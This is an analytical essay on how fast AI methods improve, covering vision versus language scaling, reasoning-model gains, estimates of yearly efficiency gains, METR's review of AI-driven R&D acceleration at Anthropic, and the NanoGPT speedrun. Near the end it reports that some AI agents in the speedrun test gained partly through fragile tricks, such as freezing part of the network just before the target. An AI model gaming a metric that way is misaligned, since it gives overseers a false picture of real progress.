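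The case is much weaker before 2020, the period that most of the Shapley comparisons cover. From the end of 2012 to the end of 2019, the compute used in the largest vision run grew about 43,000-fold. For language, the growth was about 600,000-fold if we start from the 2010 network in the table. But in January 2013 Google published a language network that had used 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and starting from that network, compute grew only 13,000-fold, slower than in vision. Ho and colleagues' comparisons start from a small network, so they show much faster growth than occurred in the largest language runs.

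Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a rough estimate of how faster scaling could change the share of progress due to methods. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, compute grew about 8,500-fold and the number of training images about 240-fold. With these inputs and their published coefficients, methods account for 45% of the gain, close to the 44% in the paper. If methods had improved by the same amount but compute had grown ten-million-fold, roughly the increase from a small recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3, the share due to methods would have been 37%. If the training set had also grown 300,000-fold, as it did between Penn Treebank and GPT-3, the share would have been 33%.

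Ho and colleagues put the figure for language over the same years at 19%. Faster growth in compute and data therefore accounts for about 12 of the 26 percentage points between the fields. This estimate is rough because the altered case assumes nearly 400 billion training images, far outside the range of the data on which the formula is based.

### Other explanations for the gap

The rest of the gap must come from differences in the metrics or formulas, or from errors in the fits. The dates can't explain it because the pairs in the first table cover nearly the same years.

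The ceiling on accuracy explains very little of the difference, because Erdil and Besiroglu's shares hardly changed when they used log-odds instead of accuracy. ImageNet's wrong labels remain a problem on either scale.

The formulas explain more of the difference between the two fields. In vision, better methods mostly save compute. From AlexNet to ViT-e, methods that save compute account for 36.0% of the gain and methods that save data for 5.6%. In language, the benefit comes mostly from using data better. From the 2012 network to GPT-3, better use of data accounts for 16.8% of the gain and better use of parameters for 2.1%.

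Vision and language share many methods, so much of the contrast probably comes from how the studies classify improvements. Erdil and Besiroglu have one term for total compute and another for the number of different images, so a training method that needs fewer passes through the same images counts as saving compute. Ho and colleagues have terms for parameters and tokens, so a method that helps a model learn more from each token counts as saving data. The low exponent for data in their fit then reduces the credit for methods in language, and Whitfill's criticism concerns that same exponent.

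The remaining explanation is the effort of labeling data. Text needs no added labels because the next word serves as the label, while a person or a machine had to label every image in ImageNet. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers needed substantial effort to match the original vision transformer without Google's private JFT collection.

This explains the first row of the table well, since ImageNet stayed the same size while language researchers moved to larger collections of text. It explains the years after 2020 less well. By then developers could train image networks on captions from the web, which cost almost nothing. Siméoni and colleagues report that the largest model in one recent family, Perception Encoder, was trained on 86 billion samples. But the compute of dedicated vision models still did not keep up with that of language models. Epoch AI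 attributes the growth for language models to the success of the transformer, but that can't be the whole reason either, because vision had its own transformer from 2020.

### Scaling vision with labels and without

Google made the largest attempts to scale up vision transformers in the usual way. Its ViT-G/14 (Zhai et al., 2021) already scored close to the limit set by ImageNet's faulty labels, so ImageNet could show little further benefit from ViT-22B (2023), which used about three times as much compute.

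Self-supervised learning uses no labels or captions. In the DINO family of methods, a program takes several crops of the same image and gives them to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to produce the same output for its crops as the teacher produces for others. The teacher is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the student. To do this well, the network must learn which features of an image stay the same from one crop to the next.

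Meta's DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as its predecessor, DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. For the main part of the training set, they grouped similar images into clusters and sampled evenly across them, which left 1.69 billion. They added images resembling those in standard datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. In short trials, a simple classifier on top of the network scored 84.8% on ImageNet when the network was trained on the raw pool and 87.2% when it was trained on the final mixture. On a test of animal and plant species, the scores were 70.1% and 87.0%.

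The finished network matched the ImageNet accuracy at which models trained with labels and captions had levelled off, and it outperformed them on tasks that require a judgement about every part of an image. A system that used it without changing its parameters set new records for locating objects and for dividing a scene into regions. Human labelling still had some influence on the comparison, because ImageNet images, without their labels, made up 10% of the training batches, and people had chosen those images to fit the test's categories.

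More training did not help on every task. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout the million steps of the main run, but accuracy at dividing a scene into regions peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell, eventually below its early level. The network was getting worse at representing which patches of an image belonged together. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this by adding an objective called Gram anchoring, which compares every patch with every other patch and penalises the student if the pattern of similarities departs from that of an earlier teacher. Within 10,000 steps, performance on these tasks had improved significantly. Without Gram anchoring, extra compute had made the network worse at these tasks, so dividing the later gain between compute and method would be rather arbitrary.

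Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained DINOv2-style networks with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images, and trained CLIP networks of the same sizes on the same images with their captions. They connected each network to the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and tested the combination on 16 sets of questions about images.

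The average score of the networks trained without captions rose by nearly the same amount each time their size doubled. CLIP mostly stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, and the networks trained without captions scored higher from 5 billion. The largest of them averaged 55.2 after it had processed 8 billion images, close to the 55.4 of Google's caption-trained SigLIP, which had processed 45 billion. Fan and colleagues used the same training settings at every size, so CLIP might have kept improving with settings chosen for larger networks.

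The measured benefit of scale depends heavily on the type of test. On ImageNet, the best network scored 86.5%, compared with 86.0% for DINOv2, which has about a sixth of the parameters. As the network trained on more images, it kept improving at reading text and charts, but its scores on other kinds of question levelled off after 2 to 4 billion images. When Fan and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, larger networks were no better than smaller ones. A study that relied on ImageNet, for training or for testing, would therefore underestimate the benefit of scale.

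The choice of training images also had a large effect. A network with 2 billion parameters scored 26.8 on the text and chart tests after training on all the images. It scored 40.4 when Fan and colleagues kept only the 1.3% of images that show charts, tables or documents, and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. Its average over all the tests also rose, from 50.8 to 53.7.

These results suggest that vision benefits from scale even without labels, at least over a sevenfold range of model sizes. They don't show that it benefits as much as language does, because neither study fits a scaling law comparable with one for text. Removing the need for labels also didn't bring vision's compute budgets up to those for language. Multiplying DINOv3's parameters by the number of patches it processed, and by the usual factor of six, gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the main run, excluding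 the teacher's compute. That is slightly less than ViT-22B used two and a half years earlier, and about 1/250 of what Llama 3.1-405B used.

Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* claims as an advantage that the model used "a fraction of compute" compared with models trained on captions. That may be true for the largest caption-trained models, but Epoch AI's figure for one version of SigLIP, which is also trained on captions, is 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP, around a thirtieth of the estimate for DINOv3.

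### When one model reads and sees

Dedicated vision models stayed small partly because the largest laboratories trained their language models to handle images instead. The model with the most training compute in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which handles text, images and speech. Training it took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 2,600 times as much as ViT-22B.

Nobody can say how much of the compute attributed to vision models went into vision. Epoch AI lists LLaVA-OV-72B, which answers questions about images, as a vision model trained with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It lists the same figure for Qwen2-72B, the language model on which LLaVA-OV-72B is built. Almost all of LLaVA-OV-72B's compute therefore went into learning from text. Counting that compute makes compute look like the main cause of progress in image understanding, but excluding it ignores the part of the system that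 interprets the question and composes the answer.

The shares from ImageNet therefore describe standalone image networks up to about 2022. They may still apply to networks like DINOv3 and SigLIP, which developers use as the image-reading part of larger systems. But they are a poor guide to how well a current assistant understands a photograph or a chart, because the assistant's architecture and most of its compute are those of a language model.

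In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured learning from text and from images separately within one model. Most multimodal models start from a trained language model, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from images, so the researchers trained theirs from scratch to predict the next word in text and to reconstruct images from noise. At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes to find the best balance between model size and amount of data. The best balance for images used far more data than the best balance for text, so a single ordinary network can't be the right size for both. A mixture of experts reduces this conflict because it can hold the many parameters that text needs without using all of them on every piece of an image.

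The vision part was not trained entirely from scratch, though, because by default the images reach the network through SigLIP 2, an image encoder already trained on more than 40 billion captioned images. Reconstructing images is also a different task from classifying them, so the result can't simply replace the exponents that Erdil and Besiroglu estimated. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) fits separate scaling laws for language and for multimodal learning, and also finds that the best division of compute differs between them.

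These studies disagree about whether images and text compete for a network's capacity. Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion of video predicted web text slightly better than one trained on the text alone. Captioned images made the predictions slightly worse, which they attribute to the style of the captions rather than the images. But *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) reports that text and vision interfere with each other. It also notes that developers often must repeat images because they have too few suitable ones for the mixture they want, and that nobody yet knows how many repetitions are worthwhile.

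## How fast are methods improving now?

The roughly eight-month halving time for language models describes pre-training up to 2023. Since then, developers have put a lot of effort into post-training, which follows the main training run, and into what a model does while it works on an answer. Studies that stop in 2023 miss most of the gains from both.

### What the older estimates leave out

The biggest change in post-training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A model attempts the same problem many times, for example in mathematics. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Models trained this way, which developers call reasoning models, learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Many can also use tools, for example to run code partway through a solution.

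A model can become much better at solving problems in this way without getting better at predicting Wikipedia articles or old newspaper text, which is what Ho and colleagues measured. Detecting the gain requires tests of problem solving, but the best models soon score so highly on these tests that the results no longer show long-run trends.

Compute also becomes harder to count. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before answering. This takes compute every time somebody uses the model but adds nothing to its training compute, so a study that compares scores with training compute attributes the whole gain to better methods. Reinforcement learning does add to training compute, but companies seldom publish how much. A study that includes the higher score but not this extra compute will overstate the progress in methods. According to Epoch AI, there is too little public data on post-training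 compute to work out a reliable trend.

### The newer estimates

Several researchers have nevertheless estimated the rate from recent models. The fastest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher matched Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates from several benchmarks. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute required fell.

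*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes three estimates of its own, mainly from a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. The table also includes a judgement by Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 language study, who reviewed all this work for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026.

| Source | Method | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with a year term | Perplexity, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
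| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Growth left over after subtracting compute | Length of tasks that AI systems complete, mostly pre-training | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model (main estimate) | Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50, across model families |
| The same | Ordinary least-squares fit | The same | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
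| The same | Direct observation of later, cheaper models | The same | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (range of estimates) |
| MIRI | Median of the fitted lines | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | not given |
| The same | Weighted mean of the fitted lines | The same | 60-fold | not given |
| The same | Scher's overall expectation for the following year | Catching up with existing models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
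| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The estimates differ widely. Over two years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 9-fold, and a 60-fold yearly gain to 3,600-fold. The halving times range from two months to seven and a half. The newer estimates are mostly faster, but they use different tests and methods from the 2024 study, so the table is weak evidence that progress has sped up. Ho thinks it may have, but says he is uncertain how fast methods improved before post-training became so important.

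Ho argues for a rate of at least several-fold a year because very different methods of estimating progress all allow for one, and individual models fit it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models, the improvement is equivalent to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. But better training data probably help a great deal on MMLU, and gains on it may not carry over to practical work. Ho thinks tuning for benchmarks should make people slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates. He also says his figure of 10 might change from one day to the next.

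### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher's estimates describe catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Forecasters need this rate to predict when a small company could match today's best model. How good the best model will be next year depends partly on frontier progress, which is the amount that better methods add to what the largest training runs can achieve.

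Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can train on the leader's outputs (distillation), read about its methods and aim at tests that the leader has shown a model can pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. Ho finds this unsurprising if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. A company at the frontier has no leader to learn from, but it can distil from a larger model of its own. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a later reasoning model, from GPT-4.5.

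Scher's way of measuring progress may exaggerate it further. His line always includes the first model to reach a given level, even if that model used compute inefficiently. Suppose the first model used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another model reached the same level with 4 × 10^24. The line would show a tenfold gain. But if a more efficient laboratory could have reached that level with 10^25 FLOP in the first year, the best methods improved only 2.5-fold, and the rest of the gain came from replacing an inefficient model with an efficient one. Models with very large training budgets, such as Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok series, could steepen several lines in this way.

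Ho uses GPT-5 and Grok 4 to show how unreliable a trend line through a few models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that saving were repeated every month, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

The median of 16-fold summarizes Scher's lines better than the mean of 60-fold, because a median over many capability levels is less affected by odd cases. The mean depends on weights he chose by judgement, and since it is so far above the median, a few steep lines probably influence it strongly. But the median doesn't help if the same few heavy models started most of the lines. Scher expected 20-fold for the following year, with an interval reaching down to 2-fold, which allows for much slower progress than his headline figure.

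Catch-up progress is not always faster than progress at the frontier, because an innovation that helps more at larger scale saves less compute at an old level of performance than at a new one. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the transformer and the LSTM, for example, imply a 230-fold catch-up gain and a 1,400-fold gain at the frontier. Catch-up estimates therefore tend to understate the gains from such innovations, even though distillation and inefficient early models raise the estimates.

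### What were the first reasoning models worth?

Ho and Berg (2025) estimated the effect of reasoning separately by comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones on benchmarks such as GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH, which contains competition problems. According to Epoch AI's summary, the early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. If pre-training methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold gain is equivalent to about two years of progress.

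This was a single jump, so it can't be converted directly into a yearly rate. Its size is in line with the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined in 2023, most of which improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Epoch AI's review includes only one yearly figure for post-training alone, a threefold gain. It comes from a safety policy by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. Multiplying it by a threefold gain from pre-training would give ninefold, close to Ho's 10, but this agreement doesn't mean much because the post-training figure has no published basis.

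The tenfold gain applies to subjects with easily checked answers. Gains from post-training vary greatly between tests, as they did for InstructGPT, and reasoning at length may do little for questions that depend on recalling an obscure fact. The figure also leaves out the compute the model uses for each answer. For a company that answers billions of questions, a model that writes ten times as much per answer could cost more overall than one with a larger training run.

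The gain may also depend on scale. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have done little for a model as small as GPT-2 and became valuable only with models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. He also cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms can change how steeply performance rises with compute. If he is right, the tenfold gain is partly due to the earlier growth in pre-training compute, and a Shapley calculation would divide the credit between that growth and reasoning training.

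### Higher scores without matching compute

Some recent gains are hard to attribute to larger training runs. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent innovations, which need growing compute to keep adding gains.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models. Releasing models more often can make a company look as if it is improving faster, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis using daily values that fill in the gaps between releases, and again using only major numbered releases. The main conclusions held. But these measures track capability from all causes, so without figures for compute they can't show how much of the rise came from methods.

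### METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders rarely get those figures. A partial exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past data on the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning, staff numbers, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 people.

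The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

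Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Including these models also makes it harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before. That argument is possible, thezvi notes, if only public models are counted.

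METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. On this view, compute could still have been growing and contributing to progress, but its yearly contribution did not rise enough to explain the acceleration, so most of the additional progress must have come from other sources.

An earlier essay, *Over eight months of progress in two*, raised the opposite possibility for Mythos. If Anthropic had trained an unusually large model, with more compute than its own trend would predict, the jump might be temporary. The essay guessed that training Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP, which would be close to the industry's longer trend. METR saw Anthropic's actual compute figures, so its conclusion carries more weight.

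### From a faster index to a yearly factor

The 1.9 is a ratio of two growth rates in an index, so it must be converted before it can go into the earlier table. A rough conversion is possible if the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose that Anthropic's training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, the long-run average for the industry, and that better methods used to multiply effective compute by another 3 each year. Effective compute then grew 13.2-fold a year. If the index now rises 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must grow by 13.2^1.9, or about 135-fold, a year. Better methods would then account for a factor of 135 / 4.4, or about 31.

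| Growth of the index relative to the earlier rate | Growth of effective compute per year | Yearly gain from better methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.3 | 29-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 1.9 | 135-fold | 31-fold |
| 2.8 | 1,370-fold | 310-fold |

On these assumptions, better methods' share of the growth in effective compute rises from 43% to 70%. But this result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. If methods started from Ho's tenfold yearly gain instead of a threefold one, a 1.9-fold acceleration would imply a gain of about 300-fold a year, which is hard to believe. Either methods had been improving more slowly than Ho thinks, or the index overstates the acceleration, or a straight line is the wrong way to convert it. Still, a doubling in the pace of the index, if real, implies much more than a doubling in the yearly factor.

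### How firm is the doubling?

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known website, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, where 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. It gives 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may be too low, which would make later growth look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests instead that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the unreleased models' scores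 and the tasks used to measure them.

The index also favours tasks that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration might not extend to messier work. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is most useful where answers are easy to check. But METR also says that the index has sometimes understated growth in practical impact, and that some growth rates may have risen again recently.

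METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add, then without AI a doubled pace would fall to 1.2 times the old rate. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without its own models, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

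Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in August the company publicly estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. A confidential version gave a central estimate just under 2, and the company thought the true figure was probably lower. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

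The most serious criticism is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that most informed the conclusions. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make the study harder to verify, but argues that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about how to read it.

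METR also had possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models for free. According to Bot Mutiny, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. Bot Mutiny also lists METR's estimates of algorithmic progress among the material Anthropic withheld. Those estimates would replace the invented starting point in the conversion above.

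## Does finding better methods itself require more compute?

METR attributes most of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI assistance with research, not to faster growth in training compute. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A better method may help only in large training runs, or researchers may need large experiments to find it.

A method whose advantage grows with compute may take little compute to find. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute, but Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. That is about 1/300 of the figure Gundlach and colleagues use for the compute of a notable 2023 model.

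### Methods that pay off at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, classifies innovations by how their gains depend on compute. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones give little or no gain at low compute but a large gain at high compute. The researchers estimated the gains of seven innovations from published papers. They tested five of these in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, counting how many training steps each version needed to match the loss of a baseline model.

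| Innovation | Classification | Gain from published papers | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier words | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
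| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent innovations together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention gets the same result as standard attention with fewer transfers to and from slow memory, so it hardly changes the number of steps. But it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

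The combined gain of 3.5 shows that methods can improve training on a small budget. But the gain fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, whereas a compute-independent gain should stay about the same. The two compute-dependent methods went from harmful to almost harmless, which fits their classification, but neither produced the large gain at scale that defines compute-dependent methods. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for the full-size version of the model.

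The reported losses also contradict some of the gains. In the larger model, the lowest loss was 3.42 with sparse attention and 3.535 with multi-query attention, both below the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a version that reaches the baseline's loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.96 and 0.93.

Multi-query attention is the paper's example of a method that seemed unimportant on small models. A transformer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel. For each word, a head calculates a query, which represents what to look for, a key, which is compared with other words' queries, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. While generating text, the model must keep the keys and values of all earlier words in memory. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set of keys and values, so the model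 stores far less.

When Noam Shazeer introduced multi-query attention in 2019, it barely changed the training time of a translation model and slightly worsened its perplexity, from 1.424 to 1.439. But it cut the time taken by the part of the model that writes the translation from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8. Nobody needed a large experiment to find this twelvefold speedup. Developers adopted the method slowly, but the need for it grew with scale, and they later used it in large models such as Google's PaLM, where memory had become a bottleneck. A comparison based on training compute misses this benefit because the savings come when people use the finished model.

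Henry Josephson, one of the paper's coauthors, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a newsletter article for Epoch AI. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better methods to compute-dependent innovations, mainly the transformer and its derivatives, and concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The 99% is a rough judgement, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a method can produce its largest gains in big training runs and still show promise in small ones, as the transformer did.

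According to Josephson, Tom Davidson objects that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods has not slowed even though there are fewer runs worldwide at the very largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which is far more than outside researchers can use. Gundlach and colleagues' experiment supports Davidson, since they detected the transformer's growing advantage with runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP. But they knew which two designs to compare, and testing hundreds of new ideas at several sizes, without knowing which will matter, would take much more compute.

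### What innovations cost to develop

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, measured the compute used for discovery more directly. He listed 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they are based on. For each, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper. He also estimated the capacity of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (one H100 supplies about 1,000).

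| Innovation | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (trillion FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits words into pieces | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| AdamW optimiser | 1.8 × 10^19 | not given |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

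ZeRO's developers needed many chips but very few operations. Their method gives mathematically the same result as the one it replaces, so they only had to show that it runs efficiently, which did not require training a model to completion. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute in this sense.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting them to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or the capacity of eight H100s would have blocked about half. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically, and that American controls on chip exports are unlikely to slow research on methods in rival countries.

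Half of the innovations may not provide half of the benefit, because the count gives a minor change to an activation function the same weight as the transformer. The transformer would have stayed within both caps, but the Chinchilla correction, which took many expensive training runs to find, presumably would have exceeded the cap on operations. Barnett acknowledges that he did not measure the value of each innovation.

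His figures also underestimate how much compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and later teams often did the large-scale testing. They may still overestimate how much was necessary, because researchers with less compute would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier. They might also look for different kinds of methods.

Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. The easy ideas may have run out, so that each new one takes more testing, or researchers may have used more compute because they had more chips. Barnett thinks the second is at least part of the explanation. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP, and a cap on compute would block far more innovations than in the past.

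Leading laboratories use a lot of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

### A race on fixed hardware

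The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, shows how far methods can improve when the hardware stays the same. Contributors race to train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28. They started from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and may change the architecture, the optimiser and the code. According to METR (2026), 82 successive records between May 2024 and April 2026 cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup.

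The contributors used little compute of their own. Two who together set about 30% of the records each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their entries, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is to be expected when an experiment takes a few minutes, but it is less likely to be true when an idea can only be tested in a week-long run.

Most of the speedup also came from ideas others had already developed. In a separate note on the first 77 records, METR (2026) divides their 31-fold gain into a factor of 6.7 from ideas imported directly, 3.0 from ideas adapted to the task and 1.6 from ideas invented in the competition. Invention accounts for only 14% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The competition therefore shows how much speedup existing knowledge can provide on fixed hardware, but it leaves out much of the compute used to gain that knowledge.

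The period since January 2025 is a better test, because by then contributors had used up most of the ready-made ideas. In about 15 months, they still cut training time by 57%, making training 2.3 times as fast. METR estimates that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, compared with about $200 in the early period. METR's figures could be far off, because they rest on interviews with two contributors and on rough estimates that an AI model generated from the code.

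A laboratory training a large model could not expect the same gain. Faster code reduces training time, as do methods that need fewer operations. Two analyses that METR cites estimate that the number of operations needed to reach GPT-2's performance has fallen 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since 2019, well below the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for language models in general. A trick can also work for a model of this size, or for this exact target loss, and not help a model a thousand times larger. Some tricks do transfer, such as Muon, an optimiser that was discovered with little compute. It appeared in the third record and was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

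### AI agents in the same race

METR also tested whether AI agents could find such improvements without human help. Six models started from record 78, an 85.56-second run from March 2026. Each had five days, access to 32 H100s, and up to $10,000 to spend on its own running costs and experiments.

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The best two, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively, about as much as one or two typical human contributions. The competition's maintainer judged that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The rest came from fragile tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. The agents mostly adjusted settings, although GPT-5.5 also made a useful change to how the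 program loads text.

METR summarises the result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same gain. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. If a 1% gain costs $2,500 of human work, the horizon is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. At $1,000 per 1%, both horizons fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. The ranking of the two models is also uncertain, since it reverses at the lowest cost.

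An agent's gains typically came early and then levelled off. METR explains this with a model from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an agent to a robot that can pick the low apples but not the high ones. Running the agent again doesn't help much, because it has already found the improvements within its reach.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own setup, which gave the agents constant access to the chips, and thinks a better one would lower the cost without raising the best speedup much. The test may also underestimate agents because the starting record already contained improvements made by AI, newer models have appeared since, and people working with agents might achieve more than either would alone. Still, the test provides no evidence that these models could replace the human contributors.

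### When would research speed itself up?

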